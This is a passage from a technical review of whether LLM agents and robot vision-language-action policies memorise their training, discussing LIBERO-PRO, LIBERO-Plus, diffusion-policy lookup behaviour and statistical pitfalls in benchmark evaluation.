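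The researchers then took 100 cases of neglect and added a description of the environment's true state to the agent's history. Success rates rose clearly for both kinds of trained agent, so the agents could often act correctly once they were told the true state. However, the description may have contained more information than the original observation, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents would have succeeded just by using what they had already seen.

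Agents also ignore useful information that they weren't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the test environments. In 97.5% of attempts in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the open model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5%. The paper calls current agents "open-loop sequence generators". That goes too far, because an agent that ignores an optional shortcut and solves the task in the ordinary way has not made a mistake, unlike one that continues to use a broken tool.

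The same study compared three fine-tuned versions of one model. In AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld tasks used the solution in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the version trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. The order was reversed on SWE-Bench, a collection of software repairs, where the version trained on similar repairs used the solution in 21.5% of attempts and the terminal-trained version in 14.8%. Training on tasks similar to the test therefore doesn't always make an agent less responsive to surprises.

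One possible reason an agent ignores a failed call is that its training loss covers only the expert's actions, not the environment's replies. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, found that this kind of training made a model worse at predicting its environment. An agent that can't predict what a working tool should return may be less likely to notice when something is wrong. But agents that were also trained to predict the replies performed about the same after supervised fine-tuning as those that weren't, and did better only after subsequent reinforcement learning. Poor prediction may therefore limit what an agent learns later without being the reason it ignores a failed call.

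## Moving, removing and replacing a robot's objects

Tests of vision-language-action models change the scene in front of the camera or the task in the instruction, because a robot policy has no list of commands to rename. Most of these tests use the simulator benchmark LIBERO.

### Why LIBERO invites memorisation

LIBERO has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations each. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that the 50 demonstrations of a task share almost the same layout. If a can of soup always stands in the same spot, moving to the soup and moving to that spot are indistinguishable in training.

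The usual evaluation doesn't separate the two either. It consists of four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10 (or Long). Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write a task as

τ = (ℓ, O, E, p₀, G)

where ℓ is the instruction, O the set of objects, E the surroundings, p₀ the distribution of starting states and G the condition for success. Each test task has the same ℓ, O, E and G as a training task. Only the starting state differs, by a shift that is almost invisible to the eye. Even ALFWorld's "seen" rooms are a harder test, because there the objects at least change places.

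### Swapped positions and nonsense instructions

LIBERO-PRO, first released in October 2025 and later revised, applies five kinds of change to these tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested three policies on it: OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. Each task had 50 episodes. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites.

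| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Colour, texture or size of the objects | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Positions of objects swapped | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Different task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(A few of the published suite averages don't match the scores for the individual tasks. With altered objects in LIBERO-10, for example, OpenVLA's task scores average 91%, not 81%. The pattern doesn't depend on these errors.)

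New colours and a paraphrased instruction are meaning-preserving changes, so a policy that replayed the movement from the demonstrations would still succeed. Swapping the objects is answer-changing. OpenVLA averages 95% on new colours and paraphrased instructions, and 0% on swapped positions and different tasks. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the benchmark's headline score hides this difference because it averages all five kinds of change. OpenVLA's total is 52%, which looks like moderate robustness. The scores for different tasks are less certain than those for swapped positions, because a fault in the benchmark's code may have given some policies the old instruction.

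The 21% average for π0.5 is also misleading. The policy never succeeded in 25 of the 40 tasks with swapped positions, but it succeeded at least 88% of the time in seven others. In the Goal suite, its 38% average comes from four tasks at 88% or more and six at zero. The distance a target moves in a swap isn't fixed, so some targets may have moved only a little, or to a place where the arm had often reached in another task. Checking either possibility requires the results for each task.

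Zhou and colleagues also show what the policies did in individual episodes. In one task, the robot has to put salad dressing into a basket. When the researchers put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the arm made the same movement and picked up the soup. When they removed the target, the arm moved in nearly the same way and the gripper closed on an empty spot. The arm also put the dressing into the basket when the instruction was "xxx".

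Zhou and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't report how often each kind happened. When the dressing was gone or the instruction was meaningless, the robot should also have done nothing, and no demonstration shows a robot doing nothing. If a scene always went with one task in training, that task is a reasonable guess when the instruction is unreadable. The tests with swapped positions are better evidence, because the requested object was still on the table and the policy could have picked it up.

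In another example, the model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction. Zhou and colleagues describe this as replaying memorised movements. The failure could also come from a lack of practice at combining tasks, which is a different problem from depending on the layout.

### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with a wider range of changes. The table gives success rates in percent for three of them, and the last column gives the average fall, in percentage points, across all ten. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with an extra camera on the robot's wrist.

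| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 62 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 60 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 40 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 30 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 25 |
| Background texture | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 23 |

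Changing the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting pose caused the largest falls, from about 95% to below 30%. The viewpoint result counts against the idea that the policies replay movements regardless of what they see, because moving the camera leaves the robot and the objects where they were, so a recorded movement would still succeed. The policies must have been using the images, but in a way that depended on seeing the scene from the usual angle, as one would expect if they had memorised a mapping from images to movements.

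Fei and colleagues also replaced the camera images with black frames. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to almost zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera, the three policies they tested still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes, using the wrist camera. This may explain why policies with a wrist camera did better under new lighting, which changes the close-up view less.

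Some layout tests added unfamiliar objects to the scene, and others moved or turned the target. Adding objects barely affected five of the policies, but moving the target significantly reduced performance. The researchers conclude that the policies had learned the objects' positions instead of what the objects are. The result with added objects limits that conclusion, though, because a policy that clutter doesn't disturb must have some way to tell the target from its surroundings.

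Success also falls further when changes are combined. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57% of episodes with a new viewpoint, 39% with a new starting pose, and 19% with both.

The other main claim is that the policies tend to ignore their instructions. The evidence is strong in one suite. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success in the Object suite barely changed, though it fell significantly on the long tasks. The researchers then changed the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task. In one case, the instruction named the butter, but the arm delivered the alphabet soup.

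But π0 lost 33 points and OpenVLA lost 50 when the instructions were reworded, so the wording did have an effect. Some of the new wordings were hard, such as "propel the flat surface used for holding food" for "push the plate", but a policy that ignored its instruction would have lost nothing. In the final version of the benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99% of the reworded Object tasks but only 53% of the reworded Goal tasks. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. The policy seems not to need the instruction when the scene is enough to identify the task, and to depend on it otherwise.

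### Where the two benchmarks disagree

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus both found that moving the target clearly lowers performance and that a policy often carries on with the old task after the instruction changes. They differ on how much performance drops when the target moves. Swapping objects in LIBERO-PRO reduced π0's success rate to zero, while the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus lowered it by only 24 points. This is partly because many of the LIBERO-Plus changes only add objects. The swap is also harsher because it puts a different object exactly where the target was.

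In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same copy of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO. It succeeded in 72.6% of LIBERO-Plus's layout tasks and 9.4% of LIBERO-PRO's swaps, so the difference comes from the tests, not the policies.

The results for OpenVLA disagree for another reason. LIBERO-PRO reports a score of 97% on the unchanged tasks and no loss when the wording changes, while LIBERO-Plus reports a fall from 76.5% to 26.8%. The 97% is almost identical to OpenVLA-OFT's starting score, so LIBERO-PRO may have tested that version or something close to it. Harder rewording in LIBERO-Plus would explain some of the remaining gap. Anyone quoting a robustness score for "OpenVLA" should therefore give the exact checkpoint and its score on the unchanged tasks.

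### Where the arm goes instead

A success rate of zero doesn't show whether the arm went to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed in each episode and counted it as a reach if it closed on the requested object. In the Spatial suite with swapped positions, SmolVLA, a small policy, reached the right object in 88.8% of episodes but completed none of the tasks, so in those episodes it failed after the grasp.

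In five tasks from the Object suite, the failures look much more like memorisation. After a swap, five of the six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old place, which now held another object. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes.

The arm could have gone to the old place for two reasons. The policy might have linked the scene as a whole to its usual movement, or the name in the instruction to a location. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third policy, TurboVLA, went to the place of the scene's original task, so the scene determined where they moved. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood during training. These three did respond to the instruction, but they used it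 to select a memorised location instead of finding the object in the image.

This explains some of the confusion about whether policies follow language instructions. The claim that they ignore instructions fits OpenVLA-OFT in the Object suite, but not the π policies. Both fail when an object moves, so a tester who only moved objects couldn't tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the two routes by which the instruction can affect π0.5's movements. In one, the part of the network that processes the image uses the object's name to pick out the object, and the part that generates movements uses the result. In the other, the movement part receives the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn without changing the image or the instruction. For this test they counted reaches more strictly, excluding those to places where another task's target had stood in training.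 By this count, the unmodified policy made 29 reaches in 200 episodes.

Blocking the route through the image reduced the number of reaches from 29 to 0. Blocking the direct route instead increased it to 64 and nearly halved how often the gripper closed at the old place. So π0.5 can find the moved object and does use this ability, but a remembered location usually overrides it. In the original layout, where both routes lead to the same spot, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.

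The researchers also strengthened the first route and suppressed the second while the policy was running, without further training. Success in the Object suite with swapped positions rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The correction added no new skill, so the improvement is hard to reconcile with the claim that π0.5 has only memorised movements. The same explanation doesn't apply to π0, which reached no moved objects with either route blocked.

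### Moving the object in steps

A swap tests only one distance. LIBERO-PRO also contains versions of the Object suite that move the target 7 to 35 cm along one axis of the tabletop. In November 2026, Singh and Kanjilal of the company ragento.ai ran the official π0.5 checkpoint and their own policy, RageVLA, on these versions, with 200 episodes per distance. The table gives success rates in percent.

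| Distance moved | π0.5, x axis | π0.5, y axis | RageVLA, x axis | RageVLA, y axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100 | 100 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| 7 cm | 91.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| 14 cm | 59.5 | 61.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| 21 cm | 39.5 | 18.5 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| 28 cm | 10.5 | 7.0 | 86.5 | 49.5 |

At 35 cm, π0.5 completed none of the episodes, even the solvable ones. RageVLA was trained on demonstrations with rearranged layouts, so the comparison can't show which feature of the system made the difference. But RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of episodes at 28 cm along the x axis, so π0.5's failures there don't mean that the task had become too hard.

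If the robot replayed one fixed movement, success should stay high for shifts of a few centimetres, because the gripper can miss the middle of an object by that much and still pick it up. Success should then drop to zero well before 14 cm, but π0.5 still succeeded about 60% of the time at that distance. The average could combine tasks that fail abruptly at different distances, but many of them would still have to tolerate a shift far wider than the gripper's margin, so the arm must have responded to where the object was.

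A general rule for finding objects should work until the object is out of reach or hard to see, so it would not produce this decline either. The policy may start along a remembered path and correct it as the object comes into view. In some support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that the part of π0.5 that generates movements attended less to the target the farther it was from the gripper, especially in the wrist camera's image. Vision could then adjust a grasp near the usual place without redirecting the arm across the table.

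The policy may also have memorised several movements. An object moved 14 cm may end up close to where another task's target stood, and the policy may already have a movement for that place. The curve rules out a single recorded path, but not a choice among several. A test would compare results at new positions near a training position from any task with results at positions far from all of them.

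Zhang and colleagues ran their own distance test in the Goal suite, moving three objects and leaving their old places empty.

| First grasp on the requested object (%) | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |

OpenVLA-OFT's results are close to those expected from pure replay, while the π policies do worse the farther an object is moved. Although π0.5 grasped every object that had moved less than 20 cm, it completed only 47.5% of those tasks.

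Smaller policies can fail after much shorter moves. In *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM* (2026), four versions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model had at most 3 successes in 20 episodes after the target moved 5 cm, and none after 10 cm. The share of episodes in which the arm reached the target fell from 70–85% to 15–55% after the 5 cm move and 5–10% after the 10 cm move. According to the paper, the distance by which the arm misses can't distinguish a memorised layout from other failures of control. A weak controller may also miss a moved object because it is accurate only on paths it has practised.

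### Giving the policy false positions

Changing one of the policy's inputs while keeping the rest fixed shows more directly what drives a movement. This is difficult in π0.5 because it works out positions from the image internally. RageVLA has a separate component that turns the main camera's image into a list of objects and their positions. The part that generates movements receives this list, along with a summary of the wrist camera's view, a summary of the whole image, the instruction and the state of the arm.

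Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the list so that every object kept its name but was listed with another object's position, while the camera images stayed correct. They also removed inputs. The table shows the success rate in the Object suite, in percent.

| Input to RageVLA | Original layout | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Object positions shuffled | 21.5 | 3 |
| Object list removed | 96.5 | 69 |
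| Wrist summary removed | 94 | 78 |

In the original layout, shuffling the listed positions cut success from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that recalled its movement from the scene or the instruction would have kept succeeding, because neither had changed. RageVLA followed the false positions, so when the list conflicts with the images, the list mostly determines where the arm goes.

Singh and Kanjilal conclude that the actions are "computed from the object list, not recalled". The evidence that this policy does not recall its actions is strong, but the claim that it computes them from the object list is slightly overstated. Removing the list did not hurt performance in the original layout, so the other inputs were enough to complete the task there. Removing an input shows whether the policy can manage without it, while falsifying the input shows which one the policy follows when inputs conflict.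 RageVLA's training also dropped inputs at random, which gave it practice at working without them but no reason to learn to disregard a complete list.

The swapped layout shows more clearly what the list contributes. Without the list, success fell to 69% in the swapped layout, compared with 96.5% in the familiar one. The remaining inputs must therefore hold some information about moved objects, but less than the list does. All of these results concern one RageVLA model in one suite, so they don't show which input drives π0.5, for which the blocked routes are the closest equivalent.

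### Heavier objects

An object can also need different handling when its position stays the same. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made familiar containers in LIBERO heavier, as if someone had filled them. Either the instruction or the image indicated the change. For example, one image showed a white mug full of coffee, and the mug's weight rose from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. Six policies attempted 23 tasks with the original and the heavier objects.

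Most of the policies lifted the heavier object the same way as before, and their success rates fell. In one episode, the mug dropped out of π0.5's gripper. Three policies moved differently, but Xu traced this to the new words or pixels rather than the weight. People lift heavier objects more slowly, but none of the policies did.

This looks like replay, but the policies could learn almost nothing else from LIBERO. The simulator assigns every object the same density, so a mug never weighs more when full. The result shows that the policies lack a general understanding of weight that would have made up for this gap in their training, though they might still learn about weight from suitable demonstrations.

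### Diffusion policies as lookup tables

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that memorisation, which has so far appeared as a defect, can be the reason a robot works so well. A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of movements and removes the noise from it in several steps, guided by the current camera images. Developers often train such policies on only 50 to 200 demonstrations, although the networks have over 100 million parameters, and continue until the policy has clearly overfitted. According to He and colleagues, the policy then works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one and repeating the movements that went with it.

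One illustration is a diffusion model that learns to generate points along the outline of a star. A large network trained on only 20 points reproduced those points, but with 100,000 it generated points along the whole outline. Robot demonstration datasets are usually closer to the 20-point case.

For the main experiment, they trained a real robot arm to grasp a cup, using one demonstration for each of 30 positions. They compared the policy's movements with the recorded ones by means of a similarity score,

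S = 1 − d(r, 1) / d(1, 2)

where d(r, 1) is the average distance between the new path and the closest recorded path, and d(1, 2) is the distance between that recorded path and the second closest. If the new path runs 1 cm from the closest recording and the two recordings are 10 cm apart, S is 0.9. Exact repetition gives 1, and a path halfway between the two recordings gives 0.5.

At the trained positions the score was close to 1, but this proves little, because repeating the demonstration is also correct there. The more informative test was with the cup between trained positions, where a policy that had learned a general rule should have produced an intermediate path. The policy's path instead closely matched one of the four neighbouring demonstrations.

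The researchers also replaced the outside camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced a movement that closely resembled one of its demonstrations, and with strange images it tended to repeat the same one or two. This shows that the policy kept to its demonstrated movements even when nothing in the image made any of them appropriate. It doesn't show that the policy chose badly, because there is no correct way to grasp a cup based on a picture of a cat. The policies tested in LIBERO-PRO did something similar when given "xxx" as an instruction.

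He and colleagues built a lookup table, called the Action Lookup Table (ALT), to test whether one would be enough. A small network converts the camera images, and in one version also the gripper's position, into a vector (a list of numbers). ALT stores the vectors for all the training images. When the robot is running, ALT finds the stored vector most similar to the current one and replays the recorded movements from that point. If the similarity is below a threshold, ALT flags the image as unfamiliar and the robot carries out a safe fallback action.

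ALT and the diffusion policy both completed the task from every trained position. ALT took about 0.009 seconds per decision and used 45.5 MB of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 GB. A method that compared raw pixels always retrieved the right recording but completed only 63.3% of the grasps.

ALT's success shows that looking up movements is sufficient for this task, but not that the diffusion policy works the same way. The evidence that it does comes from the similarity scores, which cover a single task with 30 demonstrations. He and colleagues expect that policies trained on much larger data sets may begin to generalise. π0.5 had far broader training before it was trained on LIBERO, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that π0.5 does more than look up a place.

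### When a lookup table is enough

A lookup policy can be closed-loop. It can take a new image after each short movement and look up the next movement, so it can react to a cup that moves from one trained position to another. But it can't produce a movement that no demonstration contains. It works if every situation the robot will meet is close enough to a recorded one for the recorded movement to succeed.

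A rough calculation shows what this requires. Suppose a recorded grasp works whenever the cup is within a distance r of its recorded position, and the recorded positions form a square grid with spacing d. The worst place for the cup is the centre of a grid square, at a distance of d/√2 from the nearest demonstration. The grid covers the table if d is no more than r√2, so a square area with sides of length L needs about

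N = L² / (2r²)

demonstrations. If L is 60 cm and r is 3 cm, N is 200, which is a realistic number to record. But if the robot also has to put the cup into a basket that can stand anywhere, a table of complete movements needs a demonstration for every combination of cup and basket positions, or about 40,000. Looking up the grasp and the placement separately would avoid most of this increase.

LIBERO's 50 demonstrations of each task are all near one point of such a grid. They are enough for the standard test, which stays near the same point, but they don't cover the rest of the table. That would matter in a kitchen where people move things around. It might not matter for a factory robot whose parts always arrive in the same fixture, and a fast lookup policy could be the better choice there.

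The warning flag could make lookup safer by stopping the robot when it has no suitable movement, but its usefulness depends on the threshold. In one comparison, ALT ran without the gripper's position as an input. At a threshold of 0.9, it flagged all seven unfamiliar conditions, including some in which it would have retrieved the right movement. At 0.75, it flagged two and retrieved the right movement in the other five.

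In these tests, however, the researchers changed the lighting, added objects or replaced the camera image while the cup stayed at a trained position. If the soup and the butter swap places on a table, nothing in the image is unfamiliar, so it may well not be flagged. Before relying on such a flag, a tester should check that it responds to familiar objects in new places as well as to cats and dogs.

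## Controls, sample sizes and faults in the test

Chance or faulty software can lower an agent's score after a change, as can memorisation or a harder task. All four affect experiments described above.

### Subtracting the control's change

The comparison with an untrained control is a subtraction. Let T and C be the scores of the trained agent and the control on the original test, and T′ and C′ their scores on the changed one. The part of the change that goes with the training is

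D = (T′ − T) − (C′ − C)

On the 200 ALFWorld tasks in Gu and colleagues' renaming test, the trained Gemma3-12B completed 46% with the original names and an average of 22.25% with the two sets of new names, a change of −23.75 points. Before training, the model went from 22.5% with the original names to 26% with the new ones, a change of +3.5 points. D, the change after training minus the change before it, is therefore −23.75 − 3.5 = −27.25 points. The new names did not make the game harder for the untrained model, so the trained agent's drop alone slightly understates the effect of training.

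| Model | Trained, original | Trained, new names | Untrained, original | Untrained, new names | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 30.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | −21.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 46.0 | 22.25 | 22.5 | 26.0 | −27.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.0 | 37.0 | 46.0 | 49.5 | −17.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.0 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 47.0 | −11.5 |

Testers should publish all four scores as well as D, because D alone doesn't show whether the trained model still beats the untrained one under the new names. In ALFWorld, all four models scored higher after training under the original names, but only Gemma3-4B did under the new ones, which differs from the pattern in the other environments.

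### When the control has no room to fall

A control that starts near zero cannot lose much, however hard the changed task is. This is called a floor effect. Untrained Gemma3-4B started at 7.5% in the table above, so it could lose at most 7.5 points. In Mind2Web, a web-browsing environment, GPT-5-mini scored zero with the original names and with both sets of new ones, so its published change of 0 is not evidence of stability.

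Floor effects can also make a trained agent look better than it is, because a low score has little room to fall. Gu and colleagues note that renaming often affected Agent-FLAN less than AgentLM, but in the two environments they give as examples, Agent-FLAN had started at 8.5% and 6.3%. In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld it started at zero, although its training data included ALFWorld. A different Agent-FLAN model, trained by Fu and colleagues, completed 67.2% of their ALFWorld tasks, so the zero may mean that the prompt or output format didn't suit the agent. A tester should explain such a score before renaming anything.

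Subtraction can also mislead when the control scores above zero but below the trained agent. Suppose a new command makes every model fail half of the tasks it used to complete. A trained agent drops from 80% to 40% and a control from 4% to 2%, so D is −38 points, although neither model has memorised anything. Comparing the share of its original score that each model keeps avoids this error, since both keep 50%.

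The two calculations can lead to opposite conclusions. In WebShop, trained Gemma3-4B lost 23.0 points on average and the untrained model lost 14.5, so D is −8.5, which suggests some memorisation. But the trained model kept 73% of its score and the untrained one only 49%, which suggests that training made the model less sensitive to the new names. We can't tell from these data which conclusion is right, but a control with a higher starting score would help.

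Robot tests have a worse version of this problem, because a policy with no training on the benchmark would usually complete almost nothing. One substitute is to show that a competent controller can solve the changed task. *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, by Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, does this for a task in LIBERO's Object suite. The suite's task files let the target start anywhere in a 5 by 5 cm region. But in the starting states supplied with the benchmark, six of the ten targets never change position, and the other four vary by less than 2 cm. The ten targets also share just two places on the table.

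The researchers wrote a controller that picks up whatever is at a given position. When it got the target's usual position from a lookup table, without any image or instruction, it succeeded in 25 of 30 episodes. When they varied the target's position across the full region, it succeeded in 10. Given the true position, the same controller succeeded in all 30, so the new positions were solvable and the lookup caused the failures. The experiment covers one task and doesn't show that any trained policy uses such a lookup.

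### How much of a difference is chance

A test uses a sample of possible tasks, so its score varies by chance. If an agent completes a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% interval around p is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error for a success rate p over n tasks is about ±1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% success, this is ±8.5 percentage points with 134 tasks and ±22 with 20. For partial-credit scores between 0 and 1, using the mean score as p gives an upper limit on the margin.

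| Test | Tasks or episodes | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Movie and Weather in the renaming test | 20 | ±22 |
| Maze and Wordle in the renaming test | 25 | ±20 |
| ALFWorld rewordings | 134 | ±8.5 |
| ALFWorld, SciWorld and WebShop in the renaming test | 200 | ±7 |
| One LIBERO-PRO suite with one kind of change | 500 | ±4 |
| Changed tools and feedback in the Beijing sandbox | 880 | ±3 |

The ±4-point margin for LIBERO-PRO is too narrow for most purposes, because the 500 episodes come from only ten tasks. When objects in the Goal suite changed places, π0.5 almost always succeeded in four tasks and always failed in six. More episodes of the same ten tasks would give nearly the same 38% success rate, but ten new tasks might give a different one. For a claim about new tasks, the sample size is closer to 10 than to 500, and the margin is about ±30 points.

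The published number of tasks can also be wrong. Gu and colleagues list 50 tasks for AgentBench's ALFWorld, but every score there is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20. AgentLM-13B's fall from 40% to 30% with synonyms would then be a difference of two tasks, well within chance. Its fall to 0% with symbols would be a difference of eight, which chance would produce only about once in 300 tests. The formula wrongly gives a margin of zero for a score of zero. An agent with a true success rate of 10% on such tasks would still score zero on 20 of them 12% of the time.

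A difference between two scores has a wider margin of error than either score. If the two margins are m₁ and m₂ and the errors are independent, the margin of the difference is √(m₁² + m₂²), which is about 12 points for two scores near 50% on 134 tasks. In the ALFWorld rewordings, Agent-FLAN lost 45.6 points when "using" replaced "with", far more than the margin of 11. AgentGym lost 12.7 points under "move to", only just more than the margin of 11.8. AgentRefine's average gain of 5.6 points is smaller than the margin on its original score alone.

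D combines the errors of both models on both tests. In the ALFWorld table, its margin of error is about 8 points for Gemma3-4B, 11 for Gemma3-12B and 12 for each Qwen model. The effect is therefore clear for three of the four models, but Qwen3-14B's D of −11.5 is within its margin and could be chance.

These margins are calculated as if every score were independent, although the agents attempted the same tasks before and after the change. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the tasks whose result changed. When Allada and colleagues moved the target, their lookup controller failed in 17 episodes it had completed before and succeeded in 2 it had failed. If the move made no difference, about as many episodes should change in each direction, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0007. Another version of their controller, which used a trained network to predict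 the position, fell from 19 successes to 13. It failed in 10 episodes it had completed before and succeeded in 4 it had failed. The probability of a split at least that uneven is 0.18, so the fall could well be chance. Readers can run this test only if the researchers publish the result for each task.

A difference that could be due to chance may still be real. In a smaller experiment, Allada and colleagues made the lookup controller aim 2 cm away from the target, and its successes fell from 10 out of 10 to 5. The drop was not statistically significant after correction for testing several distances, but it would be foolish to conclude that the controller tolerates a 2 cm error.

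Scores can also depend on whether the agent's outputs are sampled at random. With greedy decoding, Agent-FLAN beat AgentRefine in the original ALFWorld by 67.2% to 44.8%. When Fu and colleagues ran both agents ten times with random sampling, AgentRefine did better, averaging 60.1% to Agent-FLAN's 54.7%. The standard deviations, 2.6 and 3.9 points, measure only the variation between repeated runs of one trained model on the same tasks, not the variation from choosing other tasks or training the model again. The scores on the reworded game come from greedy decoding only, so the size of Agent-FLAN's fall may depend partly on this setting.

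### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose, as before, that errors are independent and any error makes the task fail. An agent that gets each of n steps right with probability q then succeeds with probability

S = qⁿ

If the chance of getting each step right, q, falls from 0.99 to 0.97, success in a 30-step task falls from 74% to 40%, but success in a five-step task falls only from 95% to 86%. So a larger drop in a longer game doesn't by itself mean that an agent depends more on what it has memorised. Gu and colleagues similarly suggest that renaming has less effect in environments where the agent takes only one step, since mistakes can't accumulate.

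Compounding can also create a false result when the tester subtracts a control. Suppose a change lowers every model's reliability by two percentage points per step. The trained agent drops from 0.99 to 0.97 per step, so its score over 30 steps falls 34 points, from 74% to 40%. A weaker control drops from 0.95 to 0.93, and its score falls only 10 points, from 21% to 11%. D is then −24 points, despite the same per-step loss in both models. Each keeps almost the same share of its original score, 54% for the agent and 53% for the control. This effect can't explain the result for Gemma3-12B, whose control improved, but it could explain a similar D where both models got worse.

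The independence assumption often fails for real agents. They can recover from a mistake, so not every step has to be right. In ALFWorld, an invalid command uses up one of 30 turns but otherwise does no harm. Agents can also get stuck in loops after one wrong action. And an agent trained on an expert's successful runs has seldom seen the situations that its own mistakes lead to, so its reliability may fall after the first error. *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) names this as one likely reason why its agents could get better at predicting the expert's actions without completing more tasks.

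A memorised mapping may also affect just one kind of step. In a 30-step task, if 29 steps keep a reliability of 0.99 and one falls to 0.5, success drops from 74% to 37%, about the same as when all 30 fall to 0.97. The success rate alone doesn't show whether one command is broken or all steps have become slightly less reliable. Testers should also report the share of valid actions for each type of command, how often the agent errs the first time it needs a changed command, and how often it recovers on the next attempt. Agreement with the expert's actions is a poor substitute for these measures, as the web agents show.

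### The instruction that may never have reached the robot

Zhou and colleagues store each LIBERO-PRO task in a file that contains the instruction and the condition for success. They replace the instruction to test rewording, and replace both to test a different task. But according to Singh and Kanjilal, the program that loads the tasks takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same, so the usual evaluation scripts still give the policy the original instruction.

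With such a script, the policy gets the original instruction in both tests. The rewording test is then identical to the ordinary test, so every policy looks robust to new wording. In the other test, the program checks for the new goal, so a policy that follows the original instruction fails.

A member of the benchmark's online community re-evaluated the public π0.5 model both ways. With the instruction from the file name, the overall score was 0.54, close to the 0.53 on the official leaderboard. With the instruction from inside the file, success on different tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.26, while success with reworded instructions stayed at 0.96. The new scores on different tasks ranged from 0.10 in the Object suite to 0.53 in the Spatial suite.

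These figures come from an issue thread, a public discussion attached to the benchmark's code, and Singh and Kanjilal did not rerun the test. They had little incentive to promote the figures, though, because the correction shrinks their own policy's lead on different tasks from 0.51 to 0.26. They could not determine which version of the instruction each leaderboard policy had received. π0.5 still does badly at 0.26, but until someone repeats the test, the near-zero scores of other policies on different tasks are not evidence that those policies ignore instructions.

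The same doubt applies to the episode in which a robot did its usual task when the instruction was "xxx". If that test used the same loader, the policy received the usual instruction, not "xxx". Other evidence that robot policies neglect language doesn't depend on LIBERO-PRO. Fei and colleagues found this neglect in one suite with blank instructions, and Hou and Zhao (2026) report that π0.5 has trouble understanding instructions in a benchmark that varies the instruction but keeps the objects in place.

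A tester can catch this fault by recording the exact text and images that enter the policy. It also helps to include a change that should alter the policy's behaviour. In LIBERO's Goal suite, for example, all the tasks share a scene, so a policy given the instruction for another task should do that task. If it never does, either the policy is ignoring its instructions or they aren't reaching it, and the tester can check the record to find out which.

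LIBERO-PRO's documentation says that the position test moves objects "within feasible spatial bounds", but Singh and Kanjilal found that some tasks in the distance test were impossible. At 35 cm along the x axis, the target starts out of the arm's reach in five of ten tasks. Along the y axis, the basket is off the table in one task at 28 cm and in four at 35 cm. A fifth task fails to load at 35 cm. The impossible episodes make RageVLA appear to fail suddenly along the x axis, where its success fell from 86.5% at 28 cm to 44.5% at 35 cm. With those episodes excluded, its success at 35 cm was 83%.

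The test of new surroundings moves each task to a living-room table. Five of the ten tasks in LIBERO-10 already take place there, so the benchmark's code leaves them unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also warn that replacing the surroundings sometimes makes objects on the table move at random, for reasons they hadn't identified.

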